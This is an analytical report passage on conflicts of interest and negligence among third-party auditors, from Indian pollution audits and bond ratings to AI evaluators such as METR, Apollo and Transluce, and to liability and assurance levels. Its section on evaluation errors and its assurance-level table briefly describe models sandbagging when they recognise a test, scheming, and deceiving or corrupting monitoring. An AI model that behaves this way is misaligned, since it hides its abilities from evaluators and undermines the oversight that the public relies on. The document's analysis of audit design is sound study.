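Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable.

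The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment on 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly picked 233 plants to move to a new system from 2009, while the other 240 kept the old one. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average audit and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

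Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit 29% of the time. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than very low readings. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Pollution fell too. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, a modest difference relative to the variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported their pollution accurately.

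The most telling result comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. They reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. Each firm had the same reputation to protect at both kinds of plant, so concern for reputation can't explain the difference.

It is much less clear which part of the new system produced the effect, because every plant that left the old system got all four parts. Testing every combination would have meant dividing the plants into sixteen groups of about thirty, probably too few plants per group to show much.

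Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, re-checks would do little, because plants would keep hiring lenient ones. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and also take a bribe. If the fee did not cover the tests, even a randomly assigned auditor would have to skip some. They have separate evidence only for the accuracy bonus, which seems to have improved reporting further in the second year. That evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison, and by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real.

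So the Gujarat experiment does not prove that random assignment would work without re-checks. It also did not test a levy on industry, because the money in the pool was raised for the study.

### Ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, it raised its ratings and the gap disappeared.

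Duflo and colleagues summarise two other studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that issuers pay with one that investors pay, and found that the two disagreed more about a company when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments made up of many loans. The team that monitored these ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades.

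None of these studies randomised who paid, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment. An issuer-paid agency might give higher ratings because issuers tell it more about their finances. But that would not easily explain why the disagreement grows with the amount of business at stake.

Competition among rating agencies seems to have made credit ratings less reliable. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch took business from the two older agencies, they gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. An issuer with three agencies to choose from can more easily threaten to leave. In 2008, the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge issuers upfront, which made it harder for issuers to collect several opinions and pay only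 for the best one.

This weakens the case for licensing verifiers and letting them compete for developers' business. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from reputation, since Moody's and Standard & Poor's were two of the best-known names in finance.

### OpenAI's money and a mathematics test

The best-known dispute over payment in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI published in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them. Earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the test. Its contract had prevented it from saying so before, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to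 train its models on them.

Critics did not show that OpenAI had broken that agreement. Epoch had also withheld some problems from OpenAI, so it could check the result itself. Secrecy about the funding seems to have done more damage than the funding itself. Readers who knew that OpenAI had paid Epoch could have treated the December score as a client's claim and waited for Epoch's own tests.

An auditor normally needs access to something the client has, but with FrontierMath the client, OpenAI, had access to the test problems of the attester, Epoch. OpenAI had no access to cut off, and its leverage over Epoch came from its funding and the confidentiality clause.

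### Evaluators who take no fee

METR addresses the problem of who pays the attester by accepting no funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and cannot take gifts from employees of the leading companies. It does, however, use large amounts of free tokens that AI companies supply.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test of how much those tokens matter. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

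The roughly $400,000 in credits came from OpenAI, but METR announced the same month that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in half a year. It could have paid for the credits itself with less than 1% of that, so the gift gave OpenAI little hold over it. But METR could not have bought six days of access to OpenAI's records anywhere else. Stan points out that the investigators used a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. If those models share a blind spot, the investigation may have shared it too, whoever paid.

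Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic gives the six METR employees equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

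METR published its first big report under these terms three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

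Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a company's competitors would want to know how it speeds up its research. But readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, as a hospital does with an auditor's certificate. The arrangement is still better than the earlier one for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

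No law yet requires Anthropic to keep METR on site. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the announcement that METR had no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges also objects to the personal ties between the two organisations. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the job under the independence rules for accountants.

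### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The terms are narrower than that and differ between the four groups.

Transluce, a nonprofit lab, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member on the pilot, decides requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those may be the models the public knows least about. It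 can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI provides the tools and computing power for their tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

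The rules on talking to staff may matter more than the redactions. If an employee not on an approved list contacts the assessors, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wants to report a hidden problem is unlikely to do so with the company listening. At PIP, the employees who hid the gel could have told TÜV in one conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

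OpenAI can also influence when findings appear. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing early would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's safety tests are poor, because customers may want to know that before the company has fixed them.

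Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Apollo is right, the limits could leave it unable to tell whether the models work against their users or whether the safeguards would detect it (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

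OpenAI controlled the scope, so it could do this without withholding a fee or editing a report. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Using that right takes some courage, because OpenAI also decides whether to invite Apollo back.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, fits poorly among the four. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that its client might buy has a much larger conflict of interest than any audit fee would create.

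Control over access gives both companies more influence over their evaluators than money does. In Gujarat, a plant that refused an audit risked closure, whereas an AI company that refuses an evaluator access risks some bad press, at least until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Changing who pays will therefore achieve less in AI than it did in Gujarat unless the law also gives evaluators a right to the access they need.

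### Remedies in a small field

Nobody has tested the usual remedies on AI evaluators, so how well they would work there is a matter of inference.

*Random assignment* would prevent a developer from choosing the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Evaluators could also annoy a developer without losing the next job. The main drawback is that the assigned evaluator may lack the right expertise. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants and filled in the same form, but a team that is good at testing whether a model can hack may know little about testing whether it deceives its users. A developer would also have to show valuable secrets to people it did not pick, so it would need some right to object on security grounds. If only four evaluators are qualified and two are excluded because they recently worked for the developer, the draw would be between the remaining two, but even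 that would take away much of the developer's leverage.

With a *pooled levy*, all large developers would pay into a fund that pays the evaluators. No developer could then punish a bad report by cutting off the fee. Someone independent would have to run the fund and set a price for each audit, and AI audits are harder to price than pollution readings or notaries' deeds. The small number of developers is a problem here too. If two or three companies supply most of the money and one of them campaigns to cut the levy, it threatens every evaluator's income. METR's donations work somewhat like a voluntary pool, but donors can lose interest.

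A *ban on consultancy* stops auditors from going easy on clients in the hope of selling them advice, and from judging their own work. The EU and California already have rules of this kind for some attesters. But a ban also deprives developers of good advice. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to test the training OpenAI uses to stop models from scheming, and is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control. The field is so small that the people best able to find a fault are often those the developer has already asked for help with it. A total ban could leave hardly anyone to do the audits. It seems better to let evaluators advise a developer but bar them from assessing whatever they advised on.

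Cooling-off periods are meant to stop evaluators from letting the hope of a job at a company influence their reports on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them among its protocols. They make evaluators harder to recruit, since anyone who joins gives up some job offers for a while. When they apply to people leaving a developer, they also keep out the engineers who know best where its tests are weak. If only a dozen people can do a particular kind of assessment, losing two of them for a year will delay audits. A ban that covered only the company a person had assessed would hurt recruitment less, but it would still rule out a large share of the possible employers.

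*Rotation* means replacing an auditor before it grows too close to a client, as TÜV's auditors did at PIP. Gujarat had a three-year limit throughout the old system, and auditors still filed false reports. Rotation alone does not remove the reason to please clients, because the next client also wants a lenient auditor. Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation for company auditors when it reformed the profession in 2002, although three former chairmen of America's Securities and Exchange Commission supported it. Rotation would be expensive in AI because each new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work, and Transluce's entire pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI has also engaged four of the leading evaluators at the same time, so it would have few others to rotate to.

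A *limit on income from one client* prevents an auditor from depending on a single developer for survival. Under a 15% limit, an evaluator that earned all its income equally from five frontier developers would break the rule, because each would provide 20%, even though it could hardly spread its work more widely. The limit would therefore favour large consultancies with other business over specialists. It would also have to count free tokens and office space at their market price, or a developer could get around it with gifts. METR would meet any such limit because it earns nothing from clients, but it would still depend on the companies for access.

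A *public register of conflicts* would probably have prevented the FrontierMath dispute. It would cost little, but it would expose a good deal of private information. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict, and few evaluators would want to publish that. Almost everyone would also have an entry. For example, the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, lists contributors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, along with Ball, Weil and Trout, who disagree about much of what should happen to attesters. There is nothing wrong with working on a paper together, but a register full of such links could make the important ones hard to find, so it would need to separate payments and job offers from mere acquaintance.

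The last remedy, *AEF-1*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. This makes it harder for a developer to present six weeks with selected tests as a full audit. The evaluator has to write a few extra pages, which a busy hospital manager may never read, and gets no more access. But AEF-1 is the one remedy that a small field could make stronger. If the four groups now at OpenAI all refused to work on terms below an agreed minimum, a developer would have trouble finding a credible evaluator who would accept worse terms.

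## What counts as negligence in an AI audit or evaluation?

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still do careless work. If a hospital sues over that work and the court accepts that the evaluator owed the hospital a duty of care, the hospital must also show what a careful evaluator would have done.

English courts usually judge professional negligence by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way, even if others would not. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court applied the test to a cardiologist who had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man recovering from chest pain. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision,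 so she was not negligent.

Judges can reject a profession's view of acceptable practice, though they rarely do. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a case note by the surveyors' information service isurv, quotes a 1997 ruling that a professional can be liable despite expert support if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible".

American courts have sometimes found negligence even when the defendant followed industry custom. In March 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Their radios were not working, so they missed a forecast that would have sent them into shelter. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit still held the tugs liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device.

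Courts also ask what job the professional took on. The accounting firm Grant Thornton wrongly told a building society that it could use a method called hedge accounting, which hid swings in the society's capital. The society entered contracts because of this advice, and getting out of them cost it more than £32 million. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held the firm liable because its advice was meant to guard against that risk, but halved the damages because the society had pursued an overly ambitious strategy. By the same reasoning, a lab hired to test a model for bias would not be liable for failing to notice that the model can write attack code. Contracts need to specify the job because, as *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* points out, many different activities are called third-party risk assessment.

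None of these cases involved an AI auditor, so applying them to one is an inference, though it seems a safe one in England. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that a taskforce of lawyers found existing English law largely able to deal with harm from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's reading of the taskforce's statement, concludes that Bolam still applies to clinicians who use AI.

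### When the peers disagree

AI auditors are hard to judge against their peers because their methods vary so much. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and about two-thirds were concepts or proposals. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that the few existing frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method. NIST, the US standards agency, does not expect its draft standard on AI testing to prescribe particular methods, because the methods are changing too fast.

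Even a simple question about fairness can have two reasonable answers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool picks 40 of the qualified men, 20 of the qualified women and nobody else. An auditor who looks only at qualified applicants passes the tool because it picks 80% of each group, while one who compares all applicants fails it because women are half as likely as men to be picked.

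Under Bolam, both auditors would probably not be found negligent, since each could find experts to support the method. In *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, Hand reasoned that when some operators have thought a precaution necessary, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. A New York court might therefore hold against a careless lab the same professional disagreement that protects it in London.

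The tugboat case is a limited guide to AI testing because a radio was cheap and reliable and had an obvious use, while a new way of testing a model may be expensive and of unproven value. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a formula, which some scholars dispute, under which conduct is negligent when the probability of harm times its size exceeds what the defendant gains by running the risk. The formula works for an extra scanner test whose cost and likely savings are roughly known, but the probability of harm from a dangerous ability that nobody has yet seen is close to a guess.

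It is also unclear where a court would look for peer practice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of leading developers, has described how its members use outside assessors. But these developers are the auditors' clients, and the work they usually buy may fall short of what a careful auditor would do. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on interviews with ten experts, people currently judge evaluators mostly by informal impressions of their work and reputation.

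### Where an evaluation can go wrong

An evaluator makes an error of method when it skips something that a competent evaluator could have done at the time with the same access. If nobody could have done better, the problem is a limit of the science. The difference matters in court, but a report can still be careless when the science is limited, because a careful evaluator doesn't state a conclusion that the science cannot support.

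The first issue is the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's main product but miss a riskier version that the company uses internally or has built for one customer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says New York City's hiring-audit law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor who follows a narrow legal definition is hardly careless, but one who chooses a narrow scope and then reports on the company as a whole might be.

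*Access* determines what the evaluator can see. An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model questions and read the answers. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, consider this insufficient for outside audits. If an evaluator had no other access, the developer imposed that limit.

The *choice of tests* can be wrong even under a written standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five audits of software that American crime labs use to interpret mixed DNA samples. Labs must test the software before using it. An analyst enters an estimate of how many people's DNA a sample contains, and that estimate strongly affects the result. The standard, ASB 018, was meant to cover this whole process, but the audits mostly measured the software alone. An evaluator of medical software would make the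 same mistake by testing how well it reads scans without checking what radiologists do with its answers.

*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out what a model can do, for instance by giving it tools, several attempts or extra training. A user may have months to find the right approach, so an evaluator can never prove that an ability is absent. But an evaluator who asks each question only once makes an error of method if other evaluators are known to elicit much more from similar models.

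Models can also do well or badly on a test for the wrong reasons. One such reason is *contamination*, where the test questions were in the model's training data. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to train on an auditor's questions, and that auditors plant distinctive data among the questions to detect whether a developer has broken that promise. NIST runs a programme that tests models on data they were not trained on, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. An evaluator has little excuse for relying on old public questions when private ones are available.

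*Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is much harder to deal with. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability it would use elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to investigate this properly only once they can examine a model's internals, so missing it with only black-box access is mostly due to the limits of the science. But if the model's written reasoning included a remark that the task looked like a test, and nobody at the lab had read it, the lapse would resemble TÜV's failure to notice the missing gel in PIP's purchasing records.

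Carelessness is easiest to prove in an evaluation's *statistics*. Suppose a model can write working attack code on one attempt in fifty. A lab that makes 100 independent attempts has a 13% chance of seeing no successes, while a user who makes 200 has a 98% chance of at least one. After 100 failures, the lab can rule out only success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Small samples cause the same problem in hospitals. If software finds 47 of 50 tumours in scans from one make of scanner, its true detection rate for that make could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. Calculating these margins takes almost no work, so leaving them out is an error of method. Choosing the pass mark after seeing the results is also an error of method, which is why Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions and criteria in advance.

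Poor reporting can undermine good testing. The DNA audits avoided calling errors failures and left out details outsiders would need to check the audits' claims. The experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* thought common guidance on how long evaluations should take would help, and the paper recommends that evaluators at least report the time they spent.

Finally, *updates* can make a correct report wrong. A developer may keep the same model but give it a new tool or loosen a filter. The evaluator is not at fault for a change it could not have known about, but it can state which changes would invalidate its findings.

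### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call the steps on their four-step scale AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
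| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the model's internals, sampled logs and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
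| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year and thought the top two levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

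These levels were not proposed as a legal test, but a court or legislature could use them as one. A stated level would record the job the auditor took on, which is what mattered in the Grant Thornton case. Missing cherry-picked results would be a failure in an AAL-2 audit, which is supposed to catch them, but missing a secret training run would not be a failure in an AAL-1 audit. The auditor could also price its insurance according to the level.

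The levels are still too loosely defined to do this well. AAL-1 is supposed to detect abilities that surface under "industry standard evaluation methods", so applying it requires already knowing what the standard methods are. Brundage and colleagues call their definitions preliminary and acknowledge that frontier audits lack detailed criteria that everyone accepts.

Stating the assurance level should narrow the expectation gap, much of which comes from the word "audit". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* says an audit should have an independent auditor, follow a standard and examine risks across the whole system, and concludes that most of the AI audits it reviewed are closer to evaluations. Brundage and colleagues admit that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, so calling it one seems unwise.

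A reader could also mistake the level for a safety rating. It measures the auditor's confidence, so an AAL-3 audit might conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A statement of what the audit could have missed, printed next to its conclusion, would probably help readers more than the level.

### When the developer says no

A testing lab may ask for a version of a model without its safety filters, to see what happens if someone bypasses them. If the developer refuses, the lab can test only the filtered version. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. They also want the audit report to describe what the auditor did not see and why.

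Blame should then shift to the developer only if the lab asked for what it needed and disclosed the refusal. Failing to ask is an ordinary mistake, but issuing a clean report after a refusal is worse, because the lab knew about a gap that it didn't disclose to readers.

The halved damages in the Grant Thornton case suggest that a client developer that withheld the unfiltered model would have trouble recovering its full loss from the lab. A hospital withheld nothing, so the lab should have to pay it and then try to recover a share from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the lab would probably recover little.

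Refusals are hard to avoid while access depends on the developer's goodwill. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives independent researchers and civil society no right to data. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at auditing in nine high-risk American industries and found that public bodies do more of the work where information is sensitive and harm to outsiders could be severe. It recommends that governments take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internals. A government with legal powers would not have to accept a developer's refusal.

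If every refusal of access protects the auditor from liability, a developer with something to hide and an auditor afraid of lawsuits both benefit from less access. One answer is to set a minimum, such as the access that AAL-1 requires, and not allow work done with less access to be called an audit.

### How long should a certificate last?

A one-year certificate makes little sense for a model that changes every week, since by the time it expired it would describe a version 52 updates out of date. It makes more sense for things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and automatically monitoring the system's everyday behaviour.

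Each certificate would name the version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and it would lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changed. Information security and aviation already do something similar, but nobody has agreed on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new assessment. If every update cancelled the certificate, developers might delay security fixes to keep it. But if only a new model cancelled it, a developer could add a powerful tool to the old model and keep advertising the audit.

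For software that reads scans, a workable rule might be to rerun the same secret set of scans after each update and suspend the certificate if the software finds noticeably fewer tumours. A developer who hid an update would be responsible for any harm that followed. An auditor who had agreed to monitor updates and ignored such a drop would be negligent under almost any legal test. If the auditor had agreed only to a single assessment, its main duty would be to say so and clearly date the assessment.

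### A missed ability in court

Suppose a developer hires a lab to find out whether a model can write attack code for industrial equipment. The developer wants the report for customers such as water companies. The lab has three weeks and black-box access. It gives the model 50 tasks, with one attempt at each and no tools, and the model fails them all. The lab reports that it found no dangerous ability.

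A water company reads the report and lets its contractors use the model. Two months later, a contractor testing the company's security gives the model a debugger (a program for inspecting other software as it runs) and lets it try repeatedly to write attack code. The thirtieth attempt works, and the contractor accidentally runs the code on a live system. A treatment plant shuts down, and the company loses $3 million.

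Experts tell the court that six of ten comparable labs would have tested the model the same way, and that the other four use tools and repeated attempts. Under *Bolam*, the lab probably wins. The company's best argument is that the six labs' practice is unreasonable because everyone knows users try again when something fails. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the lab probably loses if the extra attempts would have added little expense, since four labs already thought them necessary. Under either rule, the lab should win if nobody knew until after the evaluation that a debugger made such a difference, because courts judge care by what people knew at the time.

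If the lab is judged against a written standard, the result depends on the wording. If the standard requires tools and at least ten attempts per task, the lab plainly broke it, though the company would still have to show that ten attempts would probably have revealed the ability. If the standard only requires labs to "consider" repeated attempts, a paragraph explaining why the lab decided against them may be enough. Jin and colleagues found this weakness in ASB 018, where words such as "address" and "consider" let crime labs comply with little or no testing.

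*A duty to disclose limits.* Doctors in Britain must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A similar duty would have required the lab to state that it tried each task once, without tools. Because the lab didn't, it would lose if the company could show that the company would have restricted the model had it known. The lab would not have to list every conceivable test, however. In *McCulloch*, the court explained that a doctor who reasonably narrows ten possible treatments to four need only discuss those four.

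Disclosure gives the most predictable result, because the court only has to compare the report with the lab's records, not decide which experts are right about testing. But a lab could run only three tests, admit it, and avoid liability. Disclosure also does little for people who never see the report, such as the water company's customers. It therefore needs to be combined with a minimum testing requirement, even a crude one.

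### Standards first, or liability first?

Many people in the field want agreed standards before courts start awarding damages. Without them, a lab cannot know in advance what will count as careful, and a jury that already knows about the disaster may think the missing test was obviously necessary. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers some guidance for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. The UK's AI Security Institute describes it as the network's first such guidance and expects it to make evaluations easier to compare. A court could treat the document as evidence of good practice, although it is not law.

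The opposing view is that industries write serious standards once carelessness becomes expensive. Hand held tug owners liable for lacking radios even though the towing industry had not agreed to carry them. If labs are safe from lawsuits until standards exist, they have a reason to delay the standards or keep them vague. Standards can also protect bad work. Jin and colleagues judged that all five DNA audits could count as compliant with ASB 018, although they fell short of its aims at every stage. In one criminal case, the judge treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the software's results.

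In the DNA cases, courts also enforced the limits that labs set for themselves. In two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range in which the lab had shown that the software worked. This is useful, but it may favor labs that never state a range, because judges then have no limit to enforce. The five audits likewise set no limits on use based on the errors they found.

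Neither standards nor litigation moves fast enough. Brundage and colleagues note that standards usually take years to update while AI capabilities change within months, and the PIP litigation shows that courts can be even slower. It seems sensible to start with liability for failures that can be identified without an agreed testing method, such as testing the wrong version, hiding a refusal or leaving out the number of attempts. Liability for choosing the wrong test could wait until evaluators agree more about which tests are right.

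Testers also need protection from developers. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid probing for dangerous abilities, so a researcher who does it in good faith may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop called for standardised practices and legal protection for outside evaluators, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours that cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, provided that testers disclose their findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this by contract without waiting for a law. These protections need not stop a hospital from suing a testing lab over a careless report, and Brundage and colleagues warn against any version that would leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable.

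## How much liability can attesters bear?

An AI auditor might earn $400,000 for examining software that later causes $50 million of harm. Few firms would take the work if they had to pay for all of that harm, but an auditor that had to pay for none of it would have little financial reason to run an expensive test. Since the 1980s, lawyers and economists have debated how much such firms should pay, mostly with accountants and investment banks in mind. Langenbucher has extended the debate to AI, but apart from that work, applying the older proposals to AI auditors is an inference.

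In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. These people include private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant who won't sign a company's accounts can hold up a share sale without proving fraud to anyone. The accountant also gains much less from the fraud than the company does, so a penalty too small to deter the company may still deter its accountant.

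Gatekeeper liability has well-known weaknesses. Gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and they depend financially on the clients they monitor (Tuch 2017, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*).

### What makes one more test worth running

Suppose the auditor is examining software that reads chest scans. Extra testing would cost $200,000 and cut the chance of passing a flawed system from 10% to 4%. A flawed system would cause $50 million of harm. The testing therefore prevents $3 million of expected harm (6% of $50 million), far more than it costs.

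Whether the auditor runs the test depends on how much the auditor itself would have to pay. Under strict liability capped at C, testing saves the auditor 0.06 × C on average, which exceeds the test's $200,000 cost once C is above about $3.3 million. A cap at one-fifteenth of the harm can therefore be enough to make the auditor run the test, though it would leave most of the victims' losses unpaid.

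The cap may need to be higher if victims struggle to prove their claims. Suppose that 100 patients lose $500,000 each, the law caps each patient's claim separately, and only one in four can prove a claim. The auditor then pays a quarter of the combined caps, C, so C must exceed about $13.3 million, or $133,000 per patient, for the auditor to want to run the test. If the law instead sets a single cap for the whole audit, about $3.3 million is still enough, because the 25 successful patients have lost $12.5 million between them and the auditor would pay the full cap. Those patients would recover about 27 cents on the dollar. If all the claims succeed or fail together, with a one-in-four chance of success, the threshold is $13.3 million under either kind of cap.

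A start-up may not have that much to lose. If it has $2.5 million, about six audits' worth of fees, it can't pay more than that, however much it owes. Testing saves it at most $150,000, which is less than the test costs, so it skips the test. Raising the liability cap to $50 million wouldn't change that. A firm with $10 million would run the test if every victim could claim, but not if the claims had only a one-in-four chance of succeeding.

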